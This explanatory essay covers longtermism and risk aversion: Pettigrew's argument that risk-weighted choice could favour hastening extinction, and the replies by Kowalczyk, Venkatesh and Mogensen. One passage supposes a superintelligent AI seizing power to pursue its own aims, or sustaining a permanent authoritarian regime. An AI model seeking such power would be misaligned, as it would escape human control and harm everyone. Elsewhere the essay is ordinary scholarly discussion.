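# Nikhil Venkatesh on human extinction and the longtermist case for reducing existential risk

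## The longtermist case for preventing extinction, and where risk aversion enters

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists usually put great weight on reducing existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Richard Pettigrew (2022) argued that if longtermists give extra weight to the worst outcomes when choosing, they may have to work towards human extinction instead, because a surviving humanity might suffer terribly for a very long time. Pettigrew stayed agnostic on whether to accept this conclusion or treat it as a sign that part of the longtermist's moral theory is wrong.

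In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kacper Kowalczyk and Nikhil Venkatesh (2024) argue that risk aversion does not give us a reason to hasten extinction. First, they claim that we have little reason to adopt other people's attitudes to risk when our choices affect them, unless we act as their elected representatives or legal proxies. Second, adopting the attitudes of people who do not exist yet may be unworkable, since our choices partly determine who will exist and what their attitudes to risk will be. Third, even someone who ought to be very risk-averse need not favour extinction, because it may be better to work directly against whatever could make the future miserable.

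All of this concerns attitudes to risk. When Kowalczyk and Venkatesh discuss extinction, they grant Pettigrew a broadly utilitarian axiology (a theory of which outcomes are better than others, not of what anyone ought to do). This axiology counts possible future people equally with people alive now, so they do not avoid Pettigrew's conclusion by denying that future people matter.

Venkatesh is a moral and political philosopher whose research tries to bring utilitarianism and socialism together. The University of Sheffield's *Nikhil Venkatesh* page lists him as a Leverhulme Early Career Fellow who is also interested in population ethics and effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to benefit others as much as possible. In a solo paper on longtermism, *Capitalism and the Very Long Term*, Venkatesh (2025) argues that concern for the far future supports making the economy less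 capitalist, and perhaps replacing capitalism as its dominant part. His premise is weaker than the usual longtermist one, because he assumes that very long-term effects count when we evaluate an economic system but leaves open whether they count most.

### The size of the future

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, give the best-known version of the argument that Pettigrew disputes. They start from the total view, which holds that an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains. Extra happy lives add value on this view, so an extinction that prevents trillions of them is a loss on the scale of trillions of lives.

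A well-known problem for the total view is that it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population of people with excellent lives. Venkatesh has long worked on this problem. *Repugnance and perfection* (Venkatesh 2020) developed an undergraduate thesis he wrote under Teruji Thomas, who has contributed to the debate about person-affecting views. Venkatesh and MacAskill also both list among their publications a 2021 joint statement on the problem. According to MacAskill's summary in *Research*, its conclusion is that entailing the Repugnant Conclusion is not a decisive reason to reject a theory of population ethics. So Venkatesh is probably not granting a broadly utilitarian axiology only for the sake of argument.

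Greaves and MacAskill's main thesis, axiological strong longtermism, covers "the most important decision situations facing agents today", such as how a society should spend its money or how a person should choose a career. According to the thesis, every option in these situations that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. "The far future" means everything after some surprisingly distant date, say a hundred years from now. An option's value depends on what we can expect from it at the time of choosing.

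To defend the thesis, they need to estimate the most good that money can do in the near term. They use insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life in malarial regions for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They admit that a more speculative project might do better, but they think their argument would still hold even if $100 could save many more lives than this.

Then they need an estimate of how many people will live in the future. Ten billion lives per century for a million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical mammal species, gives 10^14 lives. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in his *Summary* of the paper, gets the same number from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts the billion years for which the Earth stays habitable, again at ten billion lives per century. Greaves and MacAskill regard 10^14 as very conservative because it excludes any chance of space settlement or conscious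 digital minds. Their main estimate is 10^24. An expected number depends heavily on the largest scenario one takes at all seriously. For example, a 0.01% credence that biological humans fill the Milky Way would by itself contribute 10^32 lives. Since some readers will distrust a case that rests on such small probabilities, Greaves and MacAskill run every calculation at 10^24, 10^18 and 10^14.

### Effects that last

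The longtermist argument requires that we can influence the far future, however large that future is. Most effects of most actions become impossible to predict within a few decades, and if the expected difference between our options shrinks fast enough, near-term effects will outweigh later ones. Greaves and MacAskill call this possibility the washing-out hypothesis. They respond with the idea of a persistent state, a condition that can be expected to last extremely long once the world enters it. If the world could soon enter either of two such states, one better than the other, and we can now change how likely each is, our influence lasts as long as the state does.

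Extinction is clearly a persistent state, since humanity is not going to evolve a second time. Survival is persistent too, given how long humanity could last. Assuming that people on average have lives well worth living, the total view ranks survival far above extinction at every later moment. Even on the estimate of 10^14 future lives, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth a million lives.

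Their other example is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI systems that far outperform humans in virtually every domain. Such a system might seize power to pursue its own aims. Alternatively, an authoritarian government might use one to dominate the world, suppress all opposition and then hand control to a successor system with the same ideology. Software can copy itself and does not age, so either regime could last as long as civilisation.

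Greaves and MacAskill suppose a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction over the coming century. They also suppose that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would remove 1% of that risk, lowering the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000. Each $100 then lowers it by one in a trillion. If there would otherwise be 10^24 future beings, each $100 saves a trillion lives in expectation. With 10^18 beings the figure is a million, and with 10^14 it is 100.

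Set beside their figures for asteroids and pandemics, in expected lives saved (or the equivalent) per $100, the comparison looks like this:

| Use of the money | 10^24 future beings | 10^18 | 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
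| Bednets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The right-hand column uses the most cautious count of future people. On that count, both of the straightforward extinction examples do worse than bednets, though pandemics only slightly, while the AI example still does better by a factor of 4,000. So for a reader who distrusts the larger numbers, the whole case depends on the AI example.

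That example also has the weakest evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. Their 0.1% chance of catastrophe is well below the 1–10% range of expert judgment that they report, but the claim about what $1 billion would achieve is their own estimate. They also describe a case in which their argument would fail. With 10^14 future beings, a 0.001% chance of catastrophe and only 0.001% of catastrophes averted per $1 billion, $100 would save only 0.001 lives. They call that combination unreasonable and concede that the point is contentious. But if only one of the two AI assumptions is that pessimistic, $100 still saves either 1 life or 0.1 lives with the same 10^14 future beings, and both figures are above the bednet figure.

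The figures used in the argument change over time. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill cited a 2018 survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5%. They named one major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, Open Philanthropy, which spent under $30 million a year on it. Venkatesh cites a later survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. The level of spending also matters, because the first billion dollars presumably buys more safety than the hundredth. Greaves and MacAskill say they aren't sure that strong longtermism would still hold in a world that already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects.

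Venkatesh uses economics to explain why preventing extinction is underfunded despite its value. Humanity's survival is a public good, because if someone prevents extinction, everybody benefits, whether or not they paid. Markets undersupply such goods even among the living, and future people cannot pay at all. He imagines a company with a technology, perhaps a form of AI, that is slightly useful and significantly raises the risk of extinction. Deploying it can still be profitable because most of the harm falls on outsiders, and a chief executive who holds back may lose her job to someone who won't. For the number of people at stake, Venkatesh uses Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 10^14, but he points readers to critics who think even that is too high or who distrust such numbers altogether.

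Greaves and MacAskill's argument has since appeared as a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. The abstract on MacAskill's publication list words the thesis differently from the 2021 paper. It applies the thesis to "a wide class of decision situations" rather than the most important ones, and says that the best option in those situations is in a fairly small set of options whose very long-run effects are best. It omits the second clause, about far-future benefits being much larger. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and the philosopher Christian Tarsney credit the standard arguments with establishing only a minimal form of the view, and they reach no firm conclusion on whether a more expansive form is more plausible.

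### If unlived lives are no loss

Many people reject the total view. Person-affecting views hold that what matters is how people fare, and that creating additional happy people is not in itself required or better. On such a view, extinction leaves no future person worse off, because there would be no future people. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the far-future case for preventing extinction may therefore depend on a controversial position in population ethics.

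Their fallback is the AI example, since a large population exists either way in many of the scenarios they worry about. A superintelligence with strange goals, or a dictator with a permanent police force, might well want to settle other planets and keep a vast workforce. Working on AI then changes how good or bad those lives are, and one can care about that without thinking it good to create happy people. The reply works even for those who expect the future to be bad on balance, since a bad future can still be made less bad. Thornley describes the aim as reducing the chance that the far future contains a large number of bad lives, which he takes to be important on all plausible moral views. The argument fails on a few strict person-affecting theories, which imply that futures containing different people can't be compared. Greaves and MacAskill set those theories aside as implausible for that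 reason.

The reply does a good job of protecting longtermism. It does much less for the priority of survival.

The 0.1% in the calculation covers every AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, including those in which everyone dies and nobody replaces them. Someone who sees no loss in unlived lives can count only the deaths of people already alive in those cases, so the estimates of a trillion, a million and 100 lives saved per $100 all shrink. How much they shrink depends on the share of catastrophes that leave a populated world, and the calculation doesn't separate these from the rest. But even if only one catastrophe in a thousand leaves a populated world, and sparing someone a life under such a regime is worth about as much as saving a life, $100 would still do as much good as saving 0.1 lives on the 10^14 estimate, four times the bednet figure.

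Greaves and MacAskill reach the 10^14 estimate by giving no credence to digital sentience, yet they say that the workforce in their AI futures might consist almost entirely of AIs. If those AIs feel nothing, their treatment matters to no one, and the only populated catastrophes left are those with many human subjects. For a reader who is cautious about digital minds and also sees no loss in unlived lives, the fallback is therefore worth much less than the 100 in the table. A reader who takes digital minds seriously can go back to the larger estimates.

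Someone who relies on the fallback has a strong reason to improve the futures in which there are people, but no reason from future happiness to make sure that there are any. Asteroid detection would then matter only for what it does for people now living. Worse, the fallback could count a policy as an improvement if it made a vast and wretched civilisation less likely by making an empty planet more likely. Greaves and MacAskill don't recommend such a trade, and the AI safety work they have in mind pushes towards good futures. But nothing in this reply rules the trade out, and Pettigrew's conclusion is a trade of this sort.

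Even on the total view, survival need not be the only priority. A 2025 supplement to MacAskill's "Better Futures" essays uses a simple model in which the expected value of the future is roughly the chance that we survive multiplied by how well things go if we do. It argues that, on this model, improving how well things go is of comparable priority to raising the chance of survival.

### From expected utility to risk-weighted expected utility

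The calculations so far multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Greaves and MacAskill also consider readers who are averse to risk. They think risk aversion seems to support longtermism, because longtermist projects reduce the risk of catastrophe and a cautious person should want that even more. This argument requires the catastrophe to be the worst possible outcome. On the total view, extinction has a value near zero, while a long future full of misery has a value far below zero. Preventing extinction makes that future slightly more likely, along with the happy ones.

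Pettigrew's way in is a distinction between ends and means. Consequentialism, the view that the morally best action is the one with the best outcome, says which outcomes to aim for. It does not say how to choose when we are unsure what our actions will bring about. For that we need a theory of rational choice, and the orthodox theory tells us to maximise expected utility. In the notation of Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, with p(x) for the probability of an outcome x and u(x) for its value, that is the sum over all outcomes of

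p(x) × u(x)

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed an alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, which tells us to maximise the sum over all outcomes of

[r(p(≥x)) − r(p(>x))] × u(x)

Here p(≥x) is the probability of getting something at least as good as x, and p(>x) is the probability of getting something better. The function r represents the chooser's attitude to risk. It maps each probability to a number between 0 and 1, rising continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p for every probability p, the term in square brackets is the probability of x, and the formula reduces to expected utility. Otherwise, the weight on an outcome also depends on where it ranks among the possible outcomes.

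A convenient family of risk functions is r(x) = x^k, where x now stands for a probability. The chooser is risk-neutral when k is 1, risk-averse when k is above 1, and risk-seeking when k is below 1. When k is 2, an outcome with a 1% probability has a weight of 0.01 squared, or 0.0001, if it is the best possible outcome. If it is the worst, its weight is 1 minus 0.99 squared, or 0.0199, which is 199 times as much.

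Pettigrew's example is a birdwatcher called Sheila, who is choosing between two nature reserves. At Shapwick Heath she is sure to see 49 new species. At Leighton Moss she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none, depending on whether the migration has started. Each new species gives her the same pleasure however many she has already seen, so the expected utilities are 49 and 50, and under orthodox theory she should choose Leighton Moss. Many people would think it rational to choose Shapwick Heath instead.

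Buchak's rule allows for that. A guaranteed 49 species is worth 49 whatever r is. Leighton Moss is worth 100 × r(1/2), since the other outcome contributes nothing. Sheila should therefore take the guaranteed 49 whenever r(1/2) is below 0.49. With r(x) = x^k, this requires a k of only about 1.03, which is a very slight aversion to risk. At k = 1.5 the gamble is worth about 35 guaranteed species, and at k = 2 it is worth 25.

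The detail about her pleasure matters because Pettigrew uses it to rule out economists' usual explanation of caution, which is that each extra unit of a good thing is worth less than the one before. The total view also rules this out, since it counts the trillionth happy life for as much as the first. A longtermist could therefore keep the total view unchanged and still be risk-averse in Buchak's sense. Greaves and MacAskill mention Buchak's theory in a footnote and say that the differences between accounts of risk aversion are unimportant for their purposes, but those differences matter for Pettigrew's argument.

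It is unclear how much the example can support his argument. Buchak understands a risk attitude as a person's own judgment about how to pursue their goals under uncertainty, and Sheila is choosing how to spend her own birthday. Whoever pays to make extinction more or less likely is gambling with billions of other people's lives, and it is far from obvious whose risk attitude, r, the formula should use.

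## Should we adopt the risk attitudes of the people our choices affect?

In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), Johanna Thoma considers three answers to whose attitude to risk should govern a choice made for other people. We might be free to use any rational attitude, including our own. Morality might require one particular attitude. Or we might have to defer to the people we are choosing for.

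Pettigrew gives two versions of his argument, which differ on whose risk attitude a person should use. In the weaker version, each person uses their own, so the recommendation to hasten extinction applies only to risk-averse people. In the stronger version, everyone should use an attitude drawn from those of all the people affected. Most of those people are probably risk-averse, so the recommendation applies even to someone who enjoys risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh aim their first two replies at the stronger version.

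### From Buchak's principle to Pettigrew's

Buchak (2019) argues in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* that if we know someone's attitude to risk, we should use it when choosing for them, and if we don't, we should assume they have the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. That way, nobody can reasonably complain afterwards that we took too big a risk with their life. Buchak speculates that a reasonable person could care about the worse half of the possible outcomes five times as much as the better half, but not much more. With the risk function r(x) = x^k, this corresponds to a k of about 2.6.

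We don't know how future people will feel about risk, and Buchak thinks we can't infer it from how people feel now. She concludes that decisions mainly affecting future people should be very risk-averse, and applies this to climate policy. In her example, unrestricted industry has a 5% chance of causing drastic warming, which is worth −10,000 to future people, and otherwise brings them a benefit of 500. Limiting emissions cuts the chance to 1% but gives up the benefit. Unrestricted industry has the higher expected utility, at −25 against −100, but at k = 2.5 limiting emissions scores higher, at about −248 against −764.

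Pettigrew thinks Buchak's principle is on the right track but too strict. His main example is a group of eight hikers roped together on a snowy mountain. The leader has reached a section where her fall would pull everyone down, and the weather leaves no time to consult the others. All eight value reaching the summit equally, fear injury equally and agree about the odds, but she knows that three are risk-averse enough to want to descend, while five would go on. Pettigrew thinks she should descend. If he is right, a cautious minority can outweigh a bolder majority when serious harm is possible.

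Pettigrew thinks a tiny minority can't rule out a risk. Buchak's default would forbid a risk even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the person affected would refuse it, which he finds much too strong. He also thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even if some reasonable citizens consider them too dangerous.

His amended principle therefore blends attitudes. For one person, we blend the attitudes they might have, taking account of how likely each is but giving the cautious ones extra weight. For a group, we blend the members' attitudes, again favouring the cautious. If we don't know who the members will be, we do this for each possible population and then blend the results in the same way. One method is a weighted average of the individual risk functions:

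r_G = λ₁r₁ + … + λₙrₙ

The weights λ add up to 1 and are larger for more risk-averse people, though Pettigrew doesn't say how much larger. He also limits the principle to choices that might harm someone. For example, if Budapest is sure to be a very good holiday and Bucharest will be either good or wonderful, he may pick Bucharest even when his travelling companion is risk-averse.

### Ann and Bob

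Kowalczyk and Venkatesh ask how a person's attitude to risk relates to their interests. If it is only a personal judgment, as Buchak believes, concern for their interests gives us little reason to adopt it. If it instead expresses what is best for them, we face other problems.

Two hypothetical people, Ann and Bob, each prefer a guaranteed small benefit to a gamble with a 98% chance of that benefit, a 1% chance of a large one and a 1% chance of nothing. Each also prefers a 1% chance of the large benefit to a 2% chance of the small one, since either way they will probably get nothing. No one who maximises expected utility can have both preferences, because the first requires the large benefit to be worth less than twice the small one and the second requires it to be worth more. Buchak's rule allows both. With k = 2, for example, it produces both preferences whenever the large benefit is worth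 between 4 and 200 times the small one.

Now a policy-maker has to choose between two policies that affect only Ann and Bob:

| Chance | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Ann small, Bob large | Ann large, Bob small |
| 1% | Ann small, Bob nothing | Ann nothing, Bob small |
| 98% | Ann small, Bob nothing | Ann small, Bob nothing |

The first policy gives Ann the guarantee and Bob the 1% chance of the large benefit, so both of them prefer it. But in every row the two policies produce the same pair of benefits, at most with the names swapped. An impartial policy-maker shouldn't care about the names. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that these four principles can't all be true:

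1. People's preferences about risk reflect what is in their best interest.
2. Those preferences are risk-averse in a way that Buchak's rule allows.
3. A policy is better than another if it is in the best interest of everyone affected.
4. An impartial policy-maker finds two policies equally good if they have the same chances of producing the same patterns of benefits.

They give up the first principle. Ann and Bob can still be rational, because a rational person may prefer something other than what is best for her. To defend the fourth principle, they imagine that the first policy imposes a burden on a third party. That burden seems hard to justify to the third party when the pattern of benefits will be the same either way.

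Kowalczyk and Venkatesh concede that one could avoid this conclusion by saying that impartiality concerns the prospects people face rather than the patterns of outcomes. A policy-maker would then have to be indifferent between two policies only if they gave the same set of individual prospects, perhaps to different people. The first policy gives one person a guarantee and another a 1% chance of the large benefit, while the second gives one a gamble and the other a 2% chance of the small benefit. These sets differ, so the policy-maker could favour the first policy. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find both kinds of impartiality plausible and compatible. But this escape isn't much use to the longtermists Pettigrew is addressing. Anyone who judges outcomes by total well-being has to call the two policies equal, because the totals match in every row.

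Pettigrew would give up the third principle instead. In *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), he discusses two risk-averse people, Asa and Bea. One option gives each 2 units of well-being for certain. The other gives 5 to one and nothing to the other, depending on whether the stock market rises. Both prefer the certain 2, but the gamble is sure to produce a total of 5 rather than 4, so Pettigrew says a utilitarian should choose it. He argues that we primarily have to justify to Asa and Bea the risk attitude we use, rather than the choice itself. Utilitarianism doesn't specify which rational risk attitude to use, so we can choose one by asking which we could justify to the people affected.

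He was replying to a draft by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. In the published version, *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (2024), Mogensen offers a reason to defer that doesn't depend on people's best interests. Acting for someone's sake while ignoring their own judgment about risk resembles paternalism, and respect for their will counts against it. This weakens Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's claim that we would have little reason to defer. But it comes from a Kantian kind of ethics, in which respect for persons matters apart from outcomes. According to Mogensen, a consequentialist who learns that no rational risk attitude is privileged should conclude that none is privileged at all. Utilitarianism would then permit us to defer but not require it, and the stronger version of Pettigrew's argument needs a requirement.

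### Caution or consent?

Giving extra weight to cautious people needs its own defence. Someone who ends up badly off can complain that we took too much risk, but Buchak admits she doesn't know why someone who ends up merely fine can't complain that we took too little. Still, she thinks the difference fits how we behave. A carpool driver with broken seatbelts needs her passengers' permission to drive them, but not to arrive late because she was fixing the belts. Buchak (2026) has since presented a more general framework in a conference talk, linking risky choices for another person to the problem of distributing benefits and burdens across people.

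Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that we could take people's attitudes into account more evenly, for instance by averaging all the reasonable ones. So the case for favouring caution rests on intuitions about examples. They think a simpler explanation of the hiker example is that the leader should descend because she has a duty to avoid significant risks of harm that the others have not consented to.

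They test this on two other cases. In one, a patient has agreed to a risky medical procedure that is beneficial in expectation, but we don't know the patient's attitude to risk. Intuitively, we may go ahead because the patient has consented. Pettigrew's principle seems to forbid the procedure, since the patient might well be risk-averse. Pettigrew could reply that agreeing to the procedure is evidence of the patient's attitude to that risk.

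In the other case, it seems fine to give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, even if they might be risk-averse. Pettigrew gets this result only because he restricts his principle to choices that might cause harm. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's explanation needs no such restriction because it is already about harm.

There is some evidence that people treat harm differently. A review by Pavel Atanasov, quoted in *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021), covers 18 studies with 4,784 participants. On average, people chose more cautiously for others than for themselves, but the difference was significant only where losses were possible. This fits Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's explanation and Pettigrew's restricted principle equally well.

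Suppose instead that the hiking leader knows all the others love risk but still can't ask them. She could continue under Pettigrew's principle, but would have to turn back under a strict ban on unconsented risk. Readers who think she may continue are giving some weight to the hikers' attitudes. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh claim only that the duty explains popular intuitions more naturally, not that it exists.

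### When the choice decides who is affected

Their second reply starts from the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. Many of our choices change who will exist. Suppose a policy leads to a poorer future containing different people, whose lives are still worth living. It has made none of them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Parfit's puzzle is to explain what is wrong with such a policy. On the total view, it is wrong simply because it produces less well-being.

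That answer doesn't help with Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's version, because in their cases the choice also changes whose attitude to risk counts. A longtermist who follows Pettigrew can't rank uncertain options without that attitude.

In "Earlier or Later?", you choose between having a child in your turbulent twenties and having a different child in your stable thirties. The first child is equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life and will grow up risk-averse. The second is certain to have a merely satisfied life and will grow up risk-seeking. In "City or Suburb?", your child faces an even gamble between a very happy and a very unhappy life wherever you live. The suburb is slightly more pleasant, so life there is a little better whichever way the gamble turns out. The child will be risk-averse if raised in the suburb and risk-seeking if raised in the city centre.

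For illustration, a very unhappy life counts as 0, a satisfied one as 50 and a very happy one as 100, and the suburb adds 5. The risk-averse child has k = 2 and the risk-seeking child has k = 1/2.

| Option | Two equally likely lives | Value to a risk-averse child | Value to a risk-seeking child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier (child will be risk-averse) | 100 or 0 | 25 | 71 |
| Later (child will be risk-seeking) | 50 or 50 | 50 | 50 |
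| Suburb (child will be risk-averse) | 105 or 5 | 30 | 76 |
| City (child will be risk-seeking) | 100 or 0 | 25 | 71 |

If you have the child earlier, the only person affected is risk-averse, and by that child's attitude you should have waited (a value of 50 rather than 25). If you wait, the only person affected is risk-seeking, and by that child's attitude you should have had the child earlier (71 rather than 50). A principle that makes either choice wrong once you have made it can't guide anyone, since you would have to know what you will choose before working out what to choose. It also implies that you acted wrongly in having a child who is certain to be satisfied, merely because that child will like risk.

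Kowalczyk and Venkatesh consider a fix borrowed from Krister Bykvist's work on changing preferences. *Prudence for Changing Selves* (Bykvist 2006) discusses someone who will wish they were single if they marry and wish they were married if they stay single. Bykvist concludes that how you would have felt about a life you never led doesn't matter, and that you should judge each life by the attitudes you would have while living it. Applied to risk, this means judging each option by the attitude of the child it would produce. Having the child earlier is then worth 25 and waiting is worth 50, so you should wait. If the life on offer in your thirties were less satisfying, the answer could be to have the child earlier, but there would always be an answer.

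"City or Suburb?" shows the flaw in the repair. The suburb is worth 30 by the suburban child's risk attitude, and the city is worth 71 by the city child's. The repair therefore implies that you should move to the city, even though the child there has the same chances of slightly worse lives. The suburb would be better if you applied either child's attitude to both options. The city comes out ahead only because the repair switches attitudes between options, but Buchak's theory requires one coherent attitude throughout.

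### If everyone will be risk-averse

Pettigrew expected changing populations to cause some difficulty, and his fallback was that if we would reject a risky option on behalf of each possible population, we should also reject it when we don't know which population there will be. Studies suggest that most people today are risk-averse, and he expects this to continue.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that not every possible population is likely to be risk-averse, and that the puzzle returns even if they all are, but to different degrees. The second point holds, for example, if the satisfied life in "Earlier or Later?" is lowered to 40 and the later child is slightly risk-averse, with k = 1.2. The gamble is then worth about 44 to that child, so the later child still favours having the child earlier, while the earlier child still favours waiting.

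But this doesn't quite refute the fallback as Pettigrew wrote it. He requires every possible population to reject the risky option, and being somewhat risk-averse isn't enough to guarantee that. If the satisfied life is worth 50, any two risk-averse children agree that you should wait, however risk-averse each is. So the fallback is coherent, but it depends on the very strong prediction that every population that might exist, including those in futures lasting a billion years, would be risk-averse enough to reject the risky option. Present-day studies can't establish that, and Buchak doubts that we can infer future people's attitudes from our own at all.

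Without such agreement, Pettigrew has to combine the attitudes of the possible populations, weighted by how likely each population is. That likelihood depends on what we choose, so the circularity can return. We could avoid it by using only the attitudes of people alive today, an option close to one that Kowalczyk and Venkatesh mention in a footnote but don't pursue. Since most people today seem to be risk-averse, this might even give Pettigrew the cautious attitude he needs. But we would no longer be deferring to future people, who would bear most of the risk.

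### Mogensen's objection

Mogensen objects on different grounds. Pettigrew adds up everyone's well-being in each outcome and then applies one collective risk attitude to the totals. Mogensen argues that respect for other people's attitudes instead requires working out how good the gamble is for each person, using that person's own attitude, and then adding up the results. He supports this with a case almost identical to Ann and Bob's, in which this method picks the option that both people want, while Pettigrew's ranks the two options equally.

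The alternative fails when the population varies between outcomes. If someone exists in only some outcomes, they have no level of well-being in the others, so we can't say how good the gamble is for them. Some philosophers give non-existence a value of zero, but Mogensen finds it incredible that people who don't exist have any level of well-being. He thinks it is reasonable to count only people who are certain to exist, but this would make other people's risk attitudes largely irrelevant to the long-run future.

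He also tries a more complicated rule. For each possible population, we work out how good the gamble is for each member, assuming that population exists, and add up the results. We then apply the risk attitude again across the possible populations. An example from Timothy Luke Williamson shows how this rule goes wrong. Everyone has k = 2, the three states are equally likely, and a dash means the person never exists.

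| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | – | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba, gamble G | 0 | 0 | – |
| Csaba, gamble H | 0 | 0 | 1 |

G and H differ only in state 3, where Csaba has a life worth living under H and doesn't exist under G. Yet the rule gives G a value of 6.67 and H a value of 4.56, so adding a good life makes the gamble look worse. Under G, each state has a different population, so the rule uses the totals of 4, 10 and 10. Under H, states 2 and 3 have the same population, so the rule groups those states together. Afryea and Beom-seok then each face an even chance of 10 or 0, which is worth only 2.5 to a risk-averse person, although the total is certain to be at least 10 in both states.

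Mogensen knows of no rule that works, but he doesn't prove that every rule must fail. His objection still complements Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's. Their child cases are a problem for a collective attitude, and anyone who instead judges the gamble person by person faces Mogensen's problem of people who may never exist. Neither objection affects the weaker version of Pettigrew's argument, in which the person choosing is risk-averse and doesn't consult anyone else's attitude.

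## Does risk aversion favour hastening extinction?

The weaker version of Pettigrew's argument, which applies to risk-averse people who accept the total view, rests on a small numerical model.

### Four futures and two charities

Pettigrew imagines a donor with a large sum to give away, and four possible futures. His unit of value, the utile, is one year of human life lived in constant, extraordinary pleasure. The last column gives each future's weight under Buchak's rule when r(x) = x^1.5.

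| Future | What happens | Value in utiles | Probability | Weight at k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | Ten billion people at a time for a billion years, nearly all extremely happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000000032 |
| Middling | A long mediocre future or a shorter happy one | 10^11 | about 99% | about 0.985 |
| Extinction | Humanity dies out within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 | about 0.015 |
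| Long miserable | The same numbers for the same billion years, nearly all in unremitting pain | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00000015 |

Pettigrew assumes that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good, so the long miserable future is as bad as the long happy one is good. He takes the happy future to be a hundred times more likely than the miserable one because average human well-being has risen greatly over the past thousand years, and longtermists expect this to continue.

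The donor can do nothing or support one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. The Quiet End Foundation works towards a peaceful and painless end to humanity, and raises the chance by the same amount. (Pettigrew's text has "one in ten thousand", but his formulas use 1 in 100,000.) The probabilities of the other three futures change in proportion to their original values.

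Expected utility clearly favours the Happy Future Fund. A donation raises the probability of the long happy future by about 1 in 10 billion, which adds about a billion utiles of expected utility. It also raises the probability of the long miserable future by about 1 in a trillion, which subtracts only about 10 million. For comparison, Pettigrew estimates that saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 years of life.

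The ranking flips when k rises above about 1.41. Take k = 1.5, which is only moderate risk aversion. The long happy future is the best outcome, so its weight is its probability raised to the power of 1.5, or about 3.2 in 100 million. The long miserable future is the worst outcome, so its weight is 1 minus 0.9999999^1.5, or about 15 in 100 million. The worst future is a hundred times less likely than the best one but gets almost five times the weight. Donating to the Happy Future Fund therefore makes the donor's prospects worse by about 9 million utiles on the risk-weighted scale, and donating to the Quiet End Foundation improves them by the same amount.

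Pettigrew doesn't recommend giving to the Quiet End Foundation. He thinks the conclusion must be wrong but can't find the mistake, so he stays agnostic about what to reject.

A commenter on Pettigrew's forum post, *Longtermism, risk, and extinction*, blamed the conclusion on Buchak's decision theory, which is meant to make sense of ordinary people's caution. Ordinary people, the commenter objected, would think it insane to destroy the world to avoid a 1 in 10 million risk of dystopia. Pettigrew replied that expected utility theory is also unintuitive at this scale, since it can favour a tiny increase in the chance of a billion-year future over saving a million lives today. He added that people might be rejecting the total view here rather than the theory of risk.

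### How much depends on the numbers

Pettigrew tests his result by changing the inputs. Raising the chance of extinction this century to Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 6, or to any other level, does not change the result when k is at least 1.5. The amount by which a donation changes that chance doesn't matter much either.

Assigning more value to the long happy future can change the result. For example, great art and science might be good in themselves, while a miserable world contains nothing correspondingly bad. Pettigrew finds that at k = 1.5, risk aversion still favours extinction unless such goods multiply the value of the happy future by more than about 2.5. At k = 1.6, they must multiply it by more than about 8.

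He also considers counting animals and sentient AIs. If including them multiplies all the values by the same factor, the ranking stays the same. If the AIs would exist only in the longer futures, the gap in favour of extinction widens, because there would be more minds to suffer. Pettigrew notes that the well-being of farmed animals has fallen sharply while that of humans has risen, and AIs might be treated as badly as those animals.

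The result is less robust if the long miserable future is less likely. In another forum comment, a reader questioned whether this future could be as likely as 1 in 10 million, since rulers with total control over people could just as easily make them blissful, and asked what would happen if the probability were a thousand or a million times lower. Pettigrew answered that the result is "reasonably sensitive" to this probability, but that with greater risk aversion, extinction is preferred at lower probabilities.

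That trade-off soon reaches a limit. At k = 1.5, hastening extinction is the worse option if the probability of the long miserable future is below about 1 in 24 million. At k = 2, the threshold is about 1 in 100 million, and raising k further, within the range Buchak would consider reasonable, barely changes it. This is because preventing extinction also makes the middling future more likely, and even a very cautious person gives almost full weight to an outcome with a 99% probability. If the long miserable future were a thousand times less likely, as the comment suggested, the Happy Future Fund would be the better option for every k below about 450.

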